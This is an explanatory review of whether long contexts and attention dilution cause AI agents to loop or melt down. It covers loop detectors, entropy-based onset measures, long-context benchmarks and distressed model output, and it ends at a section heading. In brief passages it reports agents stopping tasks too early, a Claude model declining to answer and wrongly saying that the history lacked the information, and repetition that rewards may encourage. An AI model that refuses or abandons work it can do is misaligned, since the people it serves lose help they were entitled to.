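# Context length and attention dilution as causes of loops and meltdowns in AI agents

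## The explanation and what it claims

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command, sometimes for hours. On long tasks, agents sometimes stop making progress. They repeat an action whose result they already have, abandon the task, or produce text that is incoherent or reads like distress. In a well-known case from the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a coding bug for a user. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* (2025) reports that Gemini then repeated the words "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

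One popular explanation is length. Everything an agent does adds to the text that the model must process before its next action. As that text grows, the model's attention spreads over more of it, the text exceeds the length the model handles well, and the output degenerates. A rival explanation is the content of the text. Errors and failed attempts accumulate in it, and the model produces more of the same. The Gemini case fits both explanations, since it came after many failures and, presumably, a lot of text.

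### Tokens and attention

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they produce new tokens one at a time. The context length is the number of tokens the model receives at a particular step. The context window is the largest context length that the model or its provider accepts, and the tokens the model is about to produce also count toward it. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists windows of 200,000 tokens for some models and a million for others.

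Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. The model scores each earlier token for relevance, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The model then takes a weighted average of the information held at those positions, so a token with a weight of 0.001 contributes almost nothing. The model repeats this many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different weights each time.

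Because the weights add up to one, every new token takes some share from the others. Suppose one relevant token counts for as much as 100 irrelevant ones. It gets half of the attention among 100 irrelevant tokens, a tenth among 900, and a hundredth among 9,900. This shrinking share is called attention dilution. A model can make up for it by scoring the relevant token higher, so the arithmetic alone does not show that a real model loses anything.

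### How an agent's history grows

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so a program called the harness has to supply the history each time. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the request and the output to the end of the existing prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. Each new prompt therefore begins with the previous one, unchanged. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of rounds.

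The context length grows with every step, and failed commands and their error messages stay in the history alongside the successful ones. When it passes a threshold, Codex performs compaction, which replaces the older history with a shorter substitute, and the run continues. Harnesses differ in how they do this. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes an agent that Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built to play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The agent's harness summarized recent actions every 100 turns and compressed the summaries themselves every 1,000.

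### The argument in four premises

A meltdown is a lasting change from coherent, if mistaken, work to looping, incoherent or distressed output. Written out, the length explanation of meltdowns runs as follows:

1. Longer contexts dilute attention, or exceed the lengths that the model's training covered.
2. This lowers the model's performance.
3. The lowered performance includes loops and incoherence, not only wrong answers.
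4. Meltdowns therefore begin when the context is long.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes nearly all of this in a few lines. In its account, attention to relevant information degrades as the context window approaches capacity, and the agent retries approaches it had already noted as failures, loses track of which files it has read, and gives shorter and less coherent responses. The passage, which is followed by a list of countermeasures, is a practitioner's description and not an experiment.

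The first two premises have the most support from people who build the models. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that every new token depletes, and adds that short sequences are more common than long ones in training data, so models have less practice with connections that span a long context. The result is context rot, the fall in performance as the text grows while the task stays the same. But Anthropic also describes this fall as gradual rather than sudden, with models still highly capable at long contexts. A gradual loss of precision should produce gradually more mistakes, whereas a meltdown is a switch from one kind of behavior to another, so the explanation needs an extra mechanism to account for the switch. Perhaps one repeated action makes the next repetition more likely, but context length may be only one of the things that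 can trigger that process.

The best-known observation of loops comes from the Pokémon agent, which tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans as its context grew well past 100,000 tokens. Google calls the observation anecdotal. The model accepted more than a million tokens, so most of its window was still empty, which fits badly with the idea that trouble starts when the window is nearly full. If length caused the repetition, it was the absolute number of tokens rather than the share of the window they filled.

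The link to meltdowns is looser still. Khanal, Tao and Zhou ran ten models through more than 23,000 attempts at tasks of varying length and looked for meltdowns in the pattern of tool calls (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026). They write that long tasks are especially prone to meltdowns, and they link this to a full context window and a model that no longer keeps track of how things stood earlier, but they leave the mechanism to future work.

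### Why a late meltdown fits several accounts

Other things besides context length grow during a run. Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 2,000. Whenever the context reaches 170,000 tokens, the harness compacts it to 30,000. The agent also has a failure count, which is the running total of its errors, rejected answers and failed commands. It melts down at step 200.

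| Step | Context length (tokens) | Failure count | Compactions so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 70,000 | 14 | 1 |
| 200 | 130,000 | 41 | 2 |

All four numbers are highest in the last row, so the cause could be the 130,000 tokens, the 41 failures, whatever was lost in the two compactions, or the 200 steps, each of which is a chance for something to go wrong.

The context had already reached 170,000 tokens twice, at steps 80 and 150, and the agent kept working both times. So crossing a fixed threshold of 130,000 tokens did not cause the meltdown. Without compaction, the context would have climbed steadily to 410,000 tokens, and we would not have even this evidence.

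Research on long tasks also has trouble separating different kinds of length. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that "long" can refer to the number of actions a task requires, the number of milestones, the depth of the chain of dependencies, the duration of the run or the amount of history the model receives. These often increase together. An agent that succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time will complete all four only about 41% of the time, even if length does no harm. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something else is lowering the rate, but that could be damage from earlier edits, a distracting transcript or a failure to recover from an early mistake. Peng and colleagues use "context rot" only for harm caused by the growing visible text.

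Loops can also cause long contexts, because an agent that repeats itself adds to its own history. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that takes 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part of it. *T1* (2026), which concerns training agents to work in a computer terminal, reports a training campaign in which a configuration error made 98.3% of attempts at a full summary fail. Left with only a short fragment of their history, the agents redid work they had finished, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Here, too little history caused the repetition, and the repetition added the extra turns. *T1* therefore notes that growth in turns may mean useful extra work, repetition that the reward encourages, or lost context.

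An agent may also repeat itself late in a run because of a habit it formed near the start. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of very long exploration tasks, attributes many failures to "in-context locking", in which an agent settles on its first assumptions and habits and never revises them. For one model, GLM-4.5, the median entropy (a measure of unpredictability) fell steadily along the sequence in three environments. But the habit also becomes more fixed as the context grows, so the timing of the repetition alone would do little to distinguish this explanation from the length explanation.

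### Three strengths of the claim

"Long contexts cause meltdowns" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

The strongest version of the explanation is that past some number of tokens, a model melts down whatever the context contains. A single coherent run at that length refutes it. The Pokémon project had such runs at moderately long contexts. Besides the main agent, it used a route-finding tool, which was the same Gemini model with a specialized prompt. This tool often had to reason over more than 100,000 tokens, and it found paths of up to 50 moves, or 150 in the extreme case. So although the main agent repeated itself, a context of 100,000 tokens does not make the model do so in every setting.

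A more modest version is that a longer context raises the probability of a meltdown. This can be stated in terms of the hazard, which is the chance that a meltdown begins at a given step if none has begun before. If two runs have had the same number of failures, steps and compactions, the one with the longer context should have the higher hazard. Coherent long runs and meltdowns in short runs are both compatible with this, so testing it requires many runs that differ in context length but are otherwise similar.

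Context length may also accompany meltdowns without causing them. Suppose the chance of a meltdown is 0.5% at every step, regardless of context length. Then about 10% of runs will have melted down by step 20 and about 63% by step 200. A plot of meltdowns against run length would show a strong relationship, even though adding tokens has no effect on the risk. The same pattern would appear if failures raised the risk and accumulated as the context grew.

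The two versions imply different fixes. If length itself raises the risk of a meltdown, cutting irrelevant text should prevent some meltdowns even when every failed attempt stays in the history. If length only accompanies the real cause, cutting that text won't help, and it would make more sense to remove the failed attempts or stop the run after a certain number of them.

### What is at stake in reading distressed output

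None of the three versions makes a long context necessary for loops or meltdowns, and distressed text seems to occur without one. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave models number puzzles with no solution and rejected every answer. Over eight turns, the mean score of Google's Gemma 27B on a frustration scale from 0 to 10 rose from 1.5 to 5.5, and more than 70% of its eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, fewer than 1% did. The paper gives the length of these conversations in turns, not tokens, and the text grew with each rejection, but eight turns are few compared with the hundreds of steps in a long agent run.

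Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) reported that when Gemini's self-reproach spread online, Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug". His description treats the text as a decoding fault, in which the model generates output token by token, a phrase that has just appeared becomes more likely to appear again, and the model gets stuck repeating it. Another interpretation is that the text expresses something inside the model that functions as distress.

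The timing of meltdowns bears on this choice. If a context full of neutral filler can produce the same despairing sentences, their content has little to do with what happened in the run, and a decoding fault becomes the better guess. If the sentences follow failures at any context length, they at least track events, but that still falls well short of showing an inner state. Soligo and colleagues name two other possibilities that their behavioral evidence cannot exclude, deliberate roleplay and statistical patterns learned from expressions of frustration in the training data. A model that had only learned such patterns would also produce distressed text after failures, because people do. Failure and a decoding fault may also explain different parts of one output. Repeated failure could have prompted Gemini's first "I am a disgrace", and a decoding fault could have produced most of the other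 85.

The choice of remedy also depends on the answer. Suppressing a stuck phrase does no harm, but Soligo and colleagues warn that training a model not to express distress might hide an internal state that still influences its behavior. They found that a short round of training cut Gemma's high-frustration responses from 35% to 0.3%. To check whether the training had removed only the words, they had to measure signs of emotion in the model's middle layers, and these had fallen too.

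## What counts as a loop or a meltdown, and how each is detected

Testing whether meltdowns follow context length requires knowing when each meltdown starts, and the measured start depends on the detector. Suppose an agent makes the same call and gets the same result at every step from step 100 on. A rule that flags the first repeat triggers at step 101. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, documentation for a platform that runs coding agents, describes a rule that needs four identical pairs of action and result, so it triggers at step 103. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection*, documentation for another agent program, describes a detector that is off unless the user turns it on. At its default thresholds, it warns after 10 repeats and blocks the call after 20, or around step 120. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the earliest and latest of these detections are almost 40,000 tokens apart.

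### Exact repeats and three hard cases

A loop is a repeated action that brings back an observation the agent already had. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule that a program can apply to a transcript. A step is a repeat if any earlier step in the run, however far back, had the same tool call with the same arguments and returned the same observation. The program ignores differences in spacing and argument order, but the observations must match byte for byte.

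Their example comes from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a task about counting clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server and got the coordinates 3,0. After some useful work elsewhere, it repeated the search twice and got 3,0 both times, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. The second and third searches are loops. The agent marked the server later in the run.

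The rule needs no judgment about what the agent was trying to do, so it is easy to apply and reproducible, but it gives wrong answers in some ordinary situations. For example, an agent might start a long build and check every minute whether it has finished. Ten replies of "still running" count as nine loops, even though the agent is right to wait. If each reply includes the elapsed time, no two replies match and the rule finds no loops, even if the build froze an hour ago. Developers patch both problems by hand. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, shows in *Doom-Loop Detection* how to exempt a status-checking tool. OpenClaw has a separate detector for polling, and it ignores durations and process numbers when it compares the results of commands.

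Rerunning a test after an edit is harder to handle. If the output changes, the rerun is not a loop. But if the edit didn't fix the bug, the test may print the same failure, and the rule counts a loop even though the agent has learned that its fix doesn't work. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, avoid this by comparing states as well as actions, since a repeated action can be useful once the state has changed. Their program steps in when an agent proposes an action that it has already taken twice in the same state. They tested it in text games, where the state is a short list that includes the agent's location and inventory. For a coding agent, the state would have to include the contents of the files.

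Some detectors in use are cruder than the exact-repeat rule. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) compares tool names and arguments but not results. Three identical calls among the last 20 trigger a warning, and the harness skips the call. An agent that runs the same test after each of three edits meets that condition even though it is working normally.

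An agent can also repeat a plan without repeating a call. For example, it might search for "timeout error", then "error on timeout", then "request timed out", and get the same useless results each time. The arguments differ, so no call repeats exactly, and OpenRouter says its detector misses changing inputs and rephrased text. Detecting these loops requires judging what the steps mean. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines a loop as a group of consecutive steps that repeats the action or intent of the previous group without advancing the task, and a language model can act as the judge. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2025) has a model mark actions that follow negative feedback and are "functionally equivalent" to earlier ones, such as opening the same empty drawer again. But the judge also makes errors, and may make more on long transcripts if it reads them whole. A study of context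 length would then measure context rot in the judge as well as in the agent.

### From a repeat to a meltdown

The exact-repeat rule has another bias, which matters more for the length question. It compares each step with every earlier step, so late steps have more chances to match. Suppose an agent picks each call at random from 1,000 possibilities, each with one fixed result, and nothing about the agent changes during the run. The chance that a step repeats an earlier one is about 1% at step 10 and 18% at step 200. These loops would clearly increase with context length even though the agent had not deteriorated. Comparing each step with only a fixed number of recent calls removes most of this effect.

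A meltdown is a lasting change, so an agent that loops once and recovers easily has not melted down. *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a coding agent that issued the same search command three times in a row, then switched to running tests after a short reminder. In the paper's experiments, which covered 1,350 bug-fixing runs, agents made a real change of course after 62% to 91% of the justified warnings about longer detours. But they fixed about as many bugs as agents without the warnings, so the detours were probably not the main obstacle in that setting.

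Loops can matter more for weaker agents. Yu and colleagues worked with Jev, a fast model that picks actions from a list without writing out its reasoning. Replacing each repeated action with Jev's next choice raised its success rate on a map-reading game from 39% to 62%. Loops also went along with failure in Chen and colleagues' runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of the runs that contained a loop and 12% of the others, though difficult tasks could have produced both the loops and the failures.

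Rules about tool calls also miss meltdowns that occur only in text. Gemini's 86 repetitions of "I am a disgrace" involved no tool call. OpenRouter therefore checks for a phrase that repeats at the end of a response and for a response identical to the previous one. OpenHands flags an agent that sends three or more messages in a row without meaningful progress. Distressed messages that vary their wording would escape OpenRouter's checks, and would also escape OpenHands' check if the agent called tools between them.

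### The Meltdown Onset Point

Khanal and colleagues tried to identify when meltdowns began without looking for repetition. They used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by length, from short to very long (taking a person two hours or more). Ten open models attempted each task three times with a plain agent and three times with one that had a scratchpad for notes, completing 23,392 runs in total.

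Their measure, the Meltdown Onset Point, rests on how varied the agent's recent tool calls are. At each step they take the last five calls and compute the entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the five calls that are of kind k. The detector fires when H exceeds 1.711 bits. (There is a second threshold, δ, which their calibration set to zero.) If two calls are of one kind, two of another and one of a third, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and H is 0.53 + 0.53 + 0.46 = 1.52 bits. Five calls can divide in only seven ways:

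| Calls of each kind | Entropy (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | no |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | no |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | no |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | no |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | no |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | yes |

The threshold is therefore met whenever five consecutive calls include at least four kinds. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads another file reaches 1.92 bits, although this is a good way to fix a bug. An agent that runs the same failing command forever stays at 0, and one that alternates between two calls never exceeds 0.97.

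The score depends on what counts as a "kind." Khanal and colleagues describe the meltdowns as agents calling the same tool repeatedly with minor changes to the arguments, or exploring dead ends. If each tool is one kind, the repeated calls score zero. If each combination of tool and arguments is a kind, the repeated calls score high, but so does reading five different files, and the detector would fire in a large share of healthy runs. It fired in few runs, so a kind is probably a tool, in which case the detector can't find the repeated calls they describe.

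The paper's detector uses thresholds from an automatic calibration on 1,590 runs of short tasks. The original plan was to check the detector against human judgment by labeling 50 runs by hand and choosing the thresholds that best reproduced the labels. The paper leaves the full hand labeling for later, and its table of precision and recall is blank, so nobody yet knows what share of the flagged runs were meltdowns.

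*Sotis*, a small software package built on the study, produced such false alarms. Its developer tested it on three meltdown scenarios and three healthy ones. At a threshold of 1.5 bits it flagged healthy, varied work, while at 2.7 bits it flagged only the three meltdowns. But the package uses a five-step window, in which entropy can't exceed 2.32 bits, so the entropy alarm can't trigger at 2.7. The package's other detectors, which look for repeated calls and repeated edits to the same file, must have caught the meltdowns.

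In other studies, low entropy is the warning sign. *Tool-Entropy Collapse* (Vicentino, 2026) examined agents that used up their budget on software tasks without declaring the work finished. They had narrowed to a few repeated calls, and the median entropy of their tool use was 0.41 times that of successful agents. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* (Duan, Shieh and colleagues) measured a different entropy, computed from the probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of its next action. It began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition started. If that is typical, even a detector that catches the first repeat records a turn and a context length from well after the trouble began.

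### What the meltdown rates show

The table gives the share of runs that Khanal and colleagues' detector flagged, with the median onset step in parentheses where there were enough cases. Each cell covers about 300 runs of the plain agent.

| Model | Short | Medium | Long | Very long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 4% (11) | 10% (14) | 5% (18) | 19% (17) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 4% (13) | 7% (16) | 4% (16) | 13% (24) |
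| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 2% (16) | 2% (11) | 4% (15) |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 1% | 4% (20) | 2% (34) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% (10) | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Five other models | 0% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

For the two models at the top, the rate is highest on the longest tasks but doesn't rise steadily with task length. Onset is also early. The harness cut tool results to 4,000 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, and limited the model's output to 2,048 tokens per step. Seventeen steps could add at most about 52,000 tokens to the original prompt, and they usually added far fewer.

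The tasks are also grouped by how long they take a person, which is a poor guide to context length. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls. Between the short and the very long tasks, partial-credit scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing, but from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering.

The harness also cut short many of the runs that would have been most informative. It stopped a run when the same call with the same arguments occurred three times within six steps, so a pure loop ended before it could fill the five-call window. It stopped a run at 120,000 input tokens, so the study has no data beyond that point. If this limit applies to the total input across all calls, a run of 20 calls could average only 6,000 tokens per call. When a model replied with text and no tool call, the harness sent up to three reminders and then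 ended the run, which would cut off a despairing monologue. A run that ended in any of these ways counted as a meltdown only if the detector had already fired.

Khanal and colleagues found that the two models with the highest meltdown rates also had the best partial-credit scores on very long tasks (0.89 for MiniMax M2.5 and 0.87 for DeepSeek V3). They attribute this to ambition, arguing that capable models attempt complex strategies that sometimes spiral, while weak ones follow rote sequences that never look chaotic and never finish the task. However, the detector flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's very long runs and only 4% of Kimi K2.5's, although both models completed 79.8% of them. If DeepSeek habitually switches tools more often, that would explain the gap at least as well as ambition. DeepSeek also failed only about 20% of these runs, so either meltdowns account for nearly all of its failures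 or the detector flagged some successful runs.

A detector that looks for repetition gives the opposite ranking. *TIDE* (2026), a set of diagnostic measures for agents, counts actions as looping when the agent returns to an earlier state of its environment and then immediately repeats the same cycle. DeepSeek-V3.2 looped in at most 0.1% of its actions in each of five environments, whereas the much smaller Mistral-7B looped in 51% of its actions on a block-stacking puzzle. On a simulated shopping site, the rate was 36.7% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 5.7% for the 30-billion version, though the larger model looped slightly more on a grid puzzle. The 19% for DeepSeek V3 is therefore not evidence that stronger models get stuck in loops more often.

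Khanal and colleagues also report evidence about why long tasks fail that doesn't depend on the detector. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 52% on very long ones, and for some models the drop was steeper than it would be if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with independent errors it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22%. The researchers infer that errors lead to more errors. But long tasks may also have harder parts. DeepSeek V3's runs ended before the first subtask was complete 2% of the time on short tasks and 11% of the time on very long ones, and by then there had usually been little time for errors or text to accumulate.

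Adding a scratchpad also failed to improve any model's partial-credit score on long and very long tasks. The agent could write notes, and the harness put them into every later prompt. Kimi K2.5 lost 0.14 and Mistral 24B lost 0.13, while six of the ten models changed by 0.03 or less. The paper's abstract overstates this as harm to all 10 models, since the paper's table classes four of them as neutral. A length effect could produce these losses, because the notes were added to the existing history and made the context longer. But writing each note also used up a step, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the extra text from the effect of the lost steps.

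### What a detector has to record

To help test whether context length causes loops and meltdowns, a detector needs to record the length of the context the model received at each step, after any compaction, along with the failure count and the number of compactions. It should also keep the calls, results and text, so that other researchers can apply a different rule to the same runs and see whether the detected onset changes. This applies whether the sign of a meltdown is a repeated call, a despairing message or a simulated shop that stops making sales.

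The record also has to show why each run ended. If the harness stops a run at 120,000 tokens, nobody knows whether a meltdown would have followed, and counting that run as meltdown-free makes long contexts look safer than they are.

The detector should also apply the same checks at every context length. By default, OpenClaw's general loop detectors are off, but another guard switches on briefly after the context overflows and the harness compacts it. This guard aborts the run if the agent makes the same call with the same result three times. In logs from a harness with these settings, every detected loop would come just after the context had been at its longest, even if loops were equally common at other times.

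## How performance falls as context grows

Language models perform worse with longer contexts. Researchers have shown this on many models and several kinds of task, so the second premise of the length explanation is generally true. But how far performance falls, and the length at which it starts to fall, vary greatly between tasks and models. Most of the experiments also score only whether the final answer is right, so their results don't show whether a model looped or made an ordinary mistake.

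### Effective context length

The size of a model's context window is a poor guide to how much text the model can use well. A model's effective context length is the length up to which it still meets a given level of performance on a given task, so it varies with the task and the level chosen.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) show how much the number can vary. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with a 128,000-token window, the facts for a problem, then filler, then the question. The table shows the model's accuracy without filler and the change, in percentage points, for each amount of filler in tokens.

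| Task | No filler | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% | −11.0 | −35.0 | −24.0 | −50.0 |
| School math problems | 86.1% | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.3 | −19.6 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% | −11.3 | −15.9 | −15.5 | −21.1 |
| Short programs | 57.3% | −5.5 | −22.0 | −16.5 | −50.0 |

If we allow the model to lose at most 10 points, its effective length is 15,000 tokens of filler for the math problems but less than 3,750 for adding three numbers, even though adding is what it does best without filler. If we allow a loss of 20 points, the effective length is at least 30,000 tokens for the math problems and 3,750 for adding. All of these lengths are small fractions of the context window.

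### RULER and NoLiMa

Early tests hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. Models soon got nearly perfect scores, partly because the question shared words with the hidden sentence. RULER, a benchmark from 2024, added harder tasks, such as keeping track of variables and answering questions from many documents. When Du and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on two of RULER's question-answering tasks, lengthening the context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered the score from 90.4% to 88.2% on one and from 71.2% to 63.2% on the other.

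NoLiMa, from early 2025, removed the words shared by the question and the sentence hidden in the text. In an example from *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report by Chroma, a company that makes retrieval software, the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum and must answer which character has been to Helsinki. To do so, it has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. Performance on such questions drops significantly as the text gets longer.

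### Adding text to a fixed task

Chroma tested 18 models in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. In the main experiments, the question and the hidden sentence that answered it stayed the same and only the surrounding text grew. Every model got worse as it did. Performance fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning, and adding other sentences that resembled the answer made the decline worse. The models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text into random order. Shuffling barely changes the number of tokens, so performance must depend on more than length.

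Another experiment used 306 questions about past conversations with a chatbot. The models saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 said the history did not contain the dates of two gardening events, though it did.

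Chroma's last experiment produced the behavior closest to a meltdown. The models had to copy a text made up of one word repeated between 25 and 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell with length in every model. Models often kept producing the repeated word until they hit the output limit, which was up to twice the length of the input. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given 2,500 repetitions of "golden", produced a long string of "-le-le-le". With 5,000 repetitions, Qwen3-8B wrote that it was not in the mood, that "I need to chill out" and that it might go to the beach, and then kept repeating the passage.

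In these tests, nobody had rejected an answer and the context contained no failed attempts. So a model can produce looping text that sounds weary without any failure to react to, which supports treating at least some distressed output as a decoding fault. But a prompt made of one repeated word is unusually likely to get a model stuck, and the output had to grow with the input, so the experiment can't separate the effects of input length and output length. Chroma also excluded random outputs and refusals from its accuracy scores. For Qwen3-8B, these made up 4.21% of all attempts, with random text starting at around 5,000 words.

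Runaway repetition did not always increase with length, either. GPT-4 Turbo tended to produce too many words when the text was 50 to 250 words long, came close to the right number at 500, and produced too few beyond that.

### Length without distraction

A model that gives a wrong answer in a long context may have failed to find the relevant facts, or found them and failed to use them. To distinguish these failures, Du and colleagues ran a separate test that asked models to recite the facts and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of essays between the facts and the question, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, about as many as without the essays. But adding the essays lowered its accuracy on the problems by 24.2 points.

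They then made the filler less and less distracting. When they replaced the essays with blank space, Llama lost 48 points on adding three numbers, and Mistral 7B, another small open model, lost 30 on the math problems. When they moved the blank space in front of the facts, so that the facts and the question were next to each other, scores still fell by up to 20 points. In the last version, which produced the table above, they blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. The only remaining difference from a short prompt was the question's later position, further from the facts. Both models still lost at least 7.9 points on every task at 30,000 tokens.

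Attention dilution can't explain this last result, because the filler received no attention. The cause must lie in the positions themselves, and so has to do with what models learn about distant tokens during training.

Two small models lost the most, and larger ones held up better. Not every model got worse at every length. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o still added the numbers perfectly but lost 7 points on the math problems, while Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on them.

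Du and colleagues also showed that shortening the context can recover much of the lost accuracy. They had Mistral recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem from the recited text alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised its accuracy on the math problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

Their paper includes an example of a wrong answer. With 25,000 spaces inserted, a model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but a few lines later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and that the problem was unsolvable. This is both incoherent and a kind of giving up, but the results record it only as a wrong answer.

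### Growing an agent's context

Unlike models answering single questions, agents collect their own context as they work. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tests agents on 15 office tasks that involve email, calendars, spreadsheets, databases and online shops. In one, the agent has to find every final exam mentioned on a course website or in emails and enter it in a spreadsheet. The researchers keep the instructions the same but vary the number of courses and messages and the amount of irrelevant material, so that reading all of it would take from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed, out of 75 at each length.

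| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.7% | 38.7% | 25.3% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

The ranking of models by effective length depends on the required score. If an agent has to complete 60% of the tasks, Claude's effective length is 64,000 tokens and GPT-5.2's is 32,000. If 35% is enough, GPT-5.2 has the longer effective length, because it still meets that level at 128,000 tokens and Claude doesn't.

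These falls are much steeper than GPT-4o's on RULER, but length may not fully explain them. A bigger course website can mean more exams to enter as well as more text to read, and the agent gets no credit for a spreadsheet with one wrong row. Even if an agent handles each record correctly 99.5% of the time at any context length, it will get all 20 records right about 90% of the time but all 400 right only about 13% of the time. The lengths in the table also describe the environment, not the agent's context at any step. The agent decides how much to read, and once its history exceeds the window, the harness cuts off the oldest part.

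Zeng and colleagues found some evidence that the amount of text matters too. They let agents write short programs that call the tools and return only the final result, so less text enters the context. On the same tasks, with 128,000 tokens of material, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. But a program also goes through a list more systematically than an agent reading page by page, which could explain part of the gain.

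LOCA-bench scores completed tasks and doesn't count loops, but it does record how many tool calls agents make. For most models, the number of calls rose with the amount of material up to about 96,000 tokens and then leveled off, even though agents had more to read. If loops had caused most of the added failures, the number of calls would probably have kept rising. The leveling off looks more like agents stopping too early. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that had to find all products in a shop that met certain conditions. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found no match, and stopped.

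Claude and DeepSeek called tools more often than the other models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two models' smaller context windows, since the harness had cut earlier results from the history and the agents had to repeat calls to get them back.

### Models from later in 2026

The decline has continued to shrink on at least one long-context test. In GraphWalks, a benchmark from OpenAI, the model receives a long list of connections between nodes and must list the nodes that meet a condition. Scores run from 0 to 100, and missing and wrong nodes both lower the score. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, quotes results from the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026. When the task was to search outward from a starting node, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 at 256,000 tokens and 68.1 at a million. The newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 and 79.4, so the drop shrank from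 about 18 points to about 12.

On an easier GraphWalks task, listing the nodes that point directly to a given node, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. If the required score is 90, the model's effective length is at least a million tokens on this task, but between 256,000 and a million on the harder one. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki on AI models, Mythos 5's search score is an average over five trials at the highest effort setting, so a model at a lower setting may do worse.

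GraphWalks gives the model everything at once, so the model never has to decide what to read or do next. Comparing its scores with those from LOCA-bench therefore doesn't show that effective length rose from 64,000 tokens to a million within months. Chroma also points out that a longer GraphWalks input contains a bigger graph, which makes the search harder, so the 12-point difference overstates the effect of length.

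Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a context window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but that figure doesn't measure how much context the model can use effectively. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Long runs can therefore stay productive, but they don't necessarily involve long contexts, because a harness can keep each context short throughout by compacting often or splitting the work among several agents.

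### Why lower accuracy does not mean more loops

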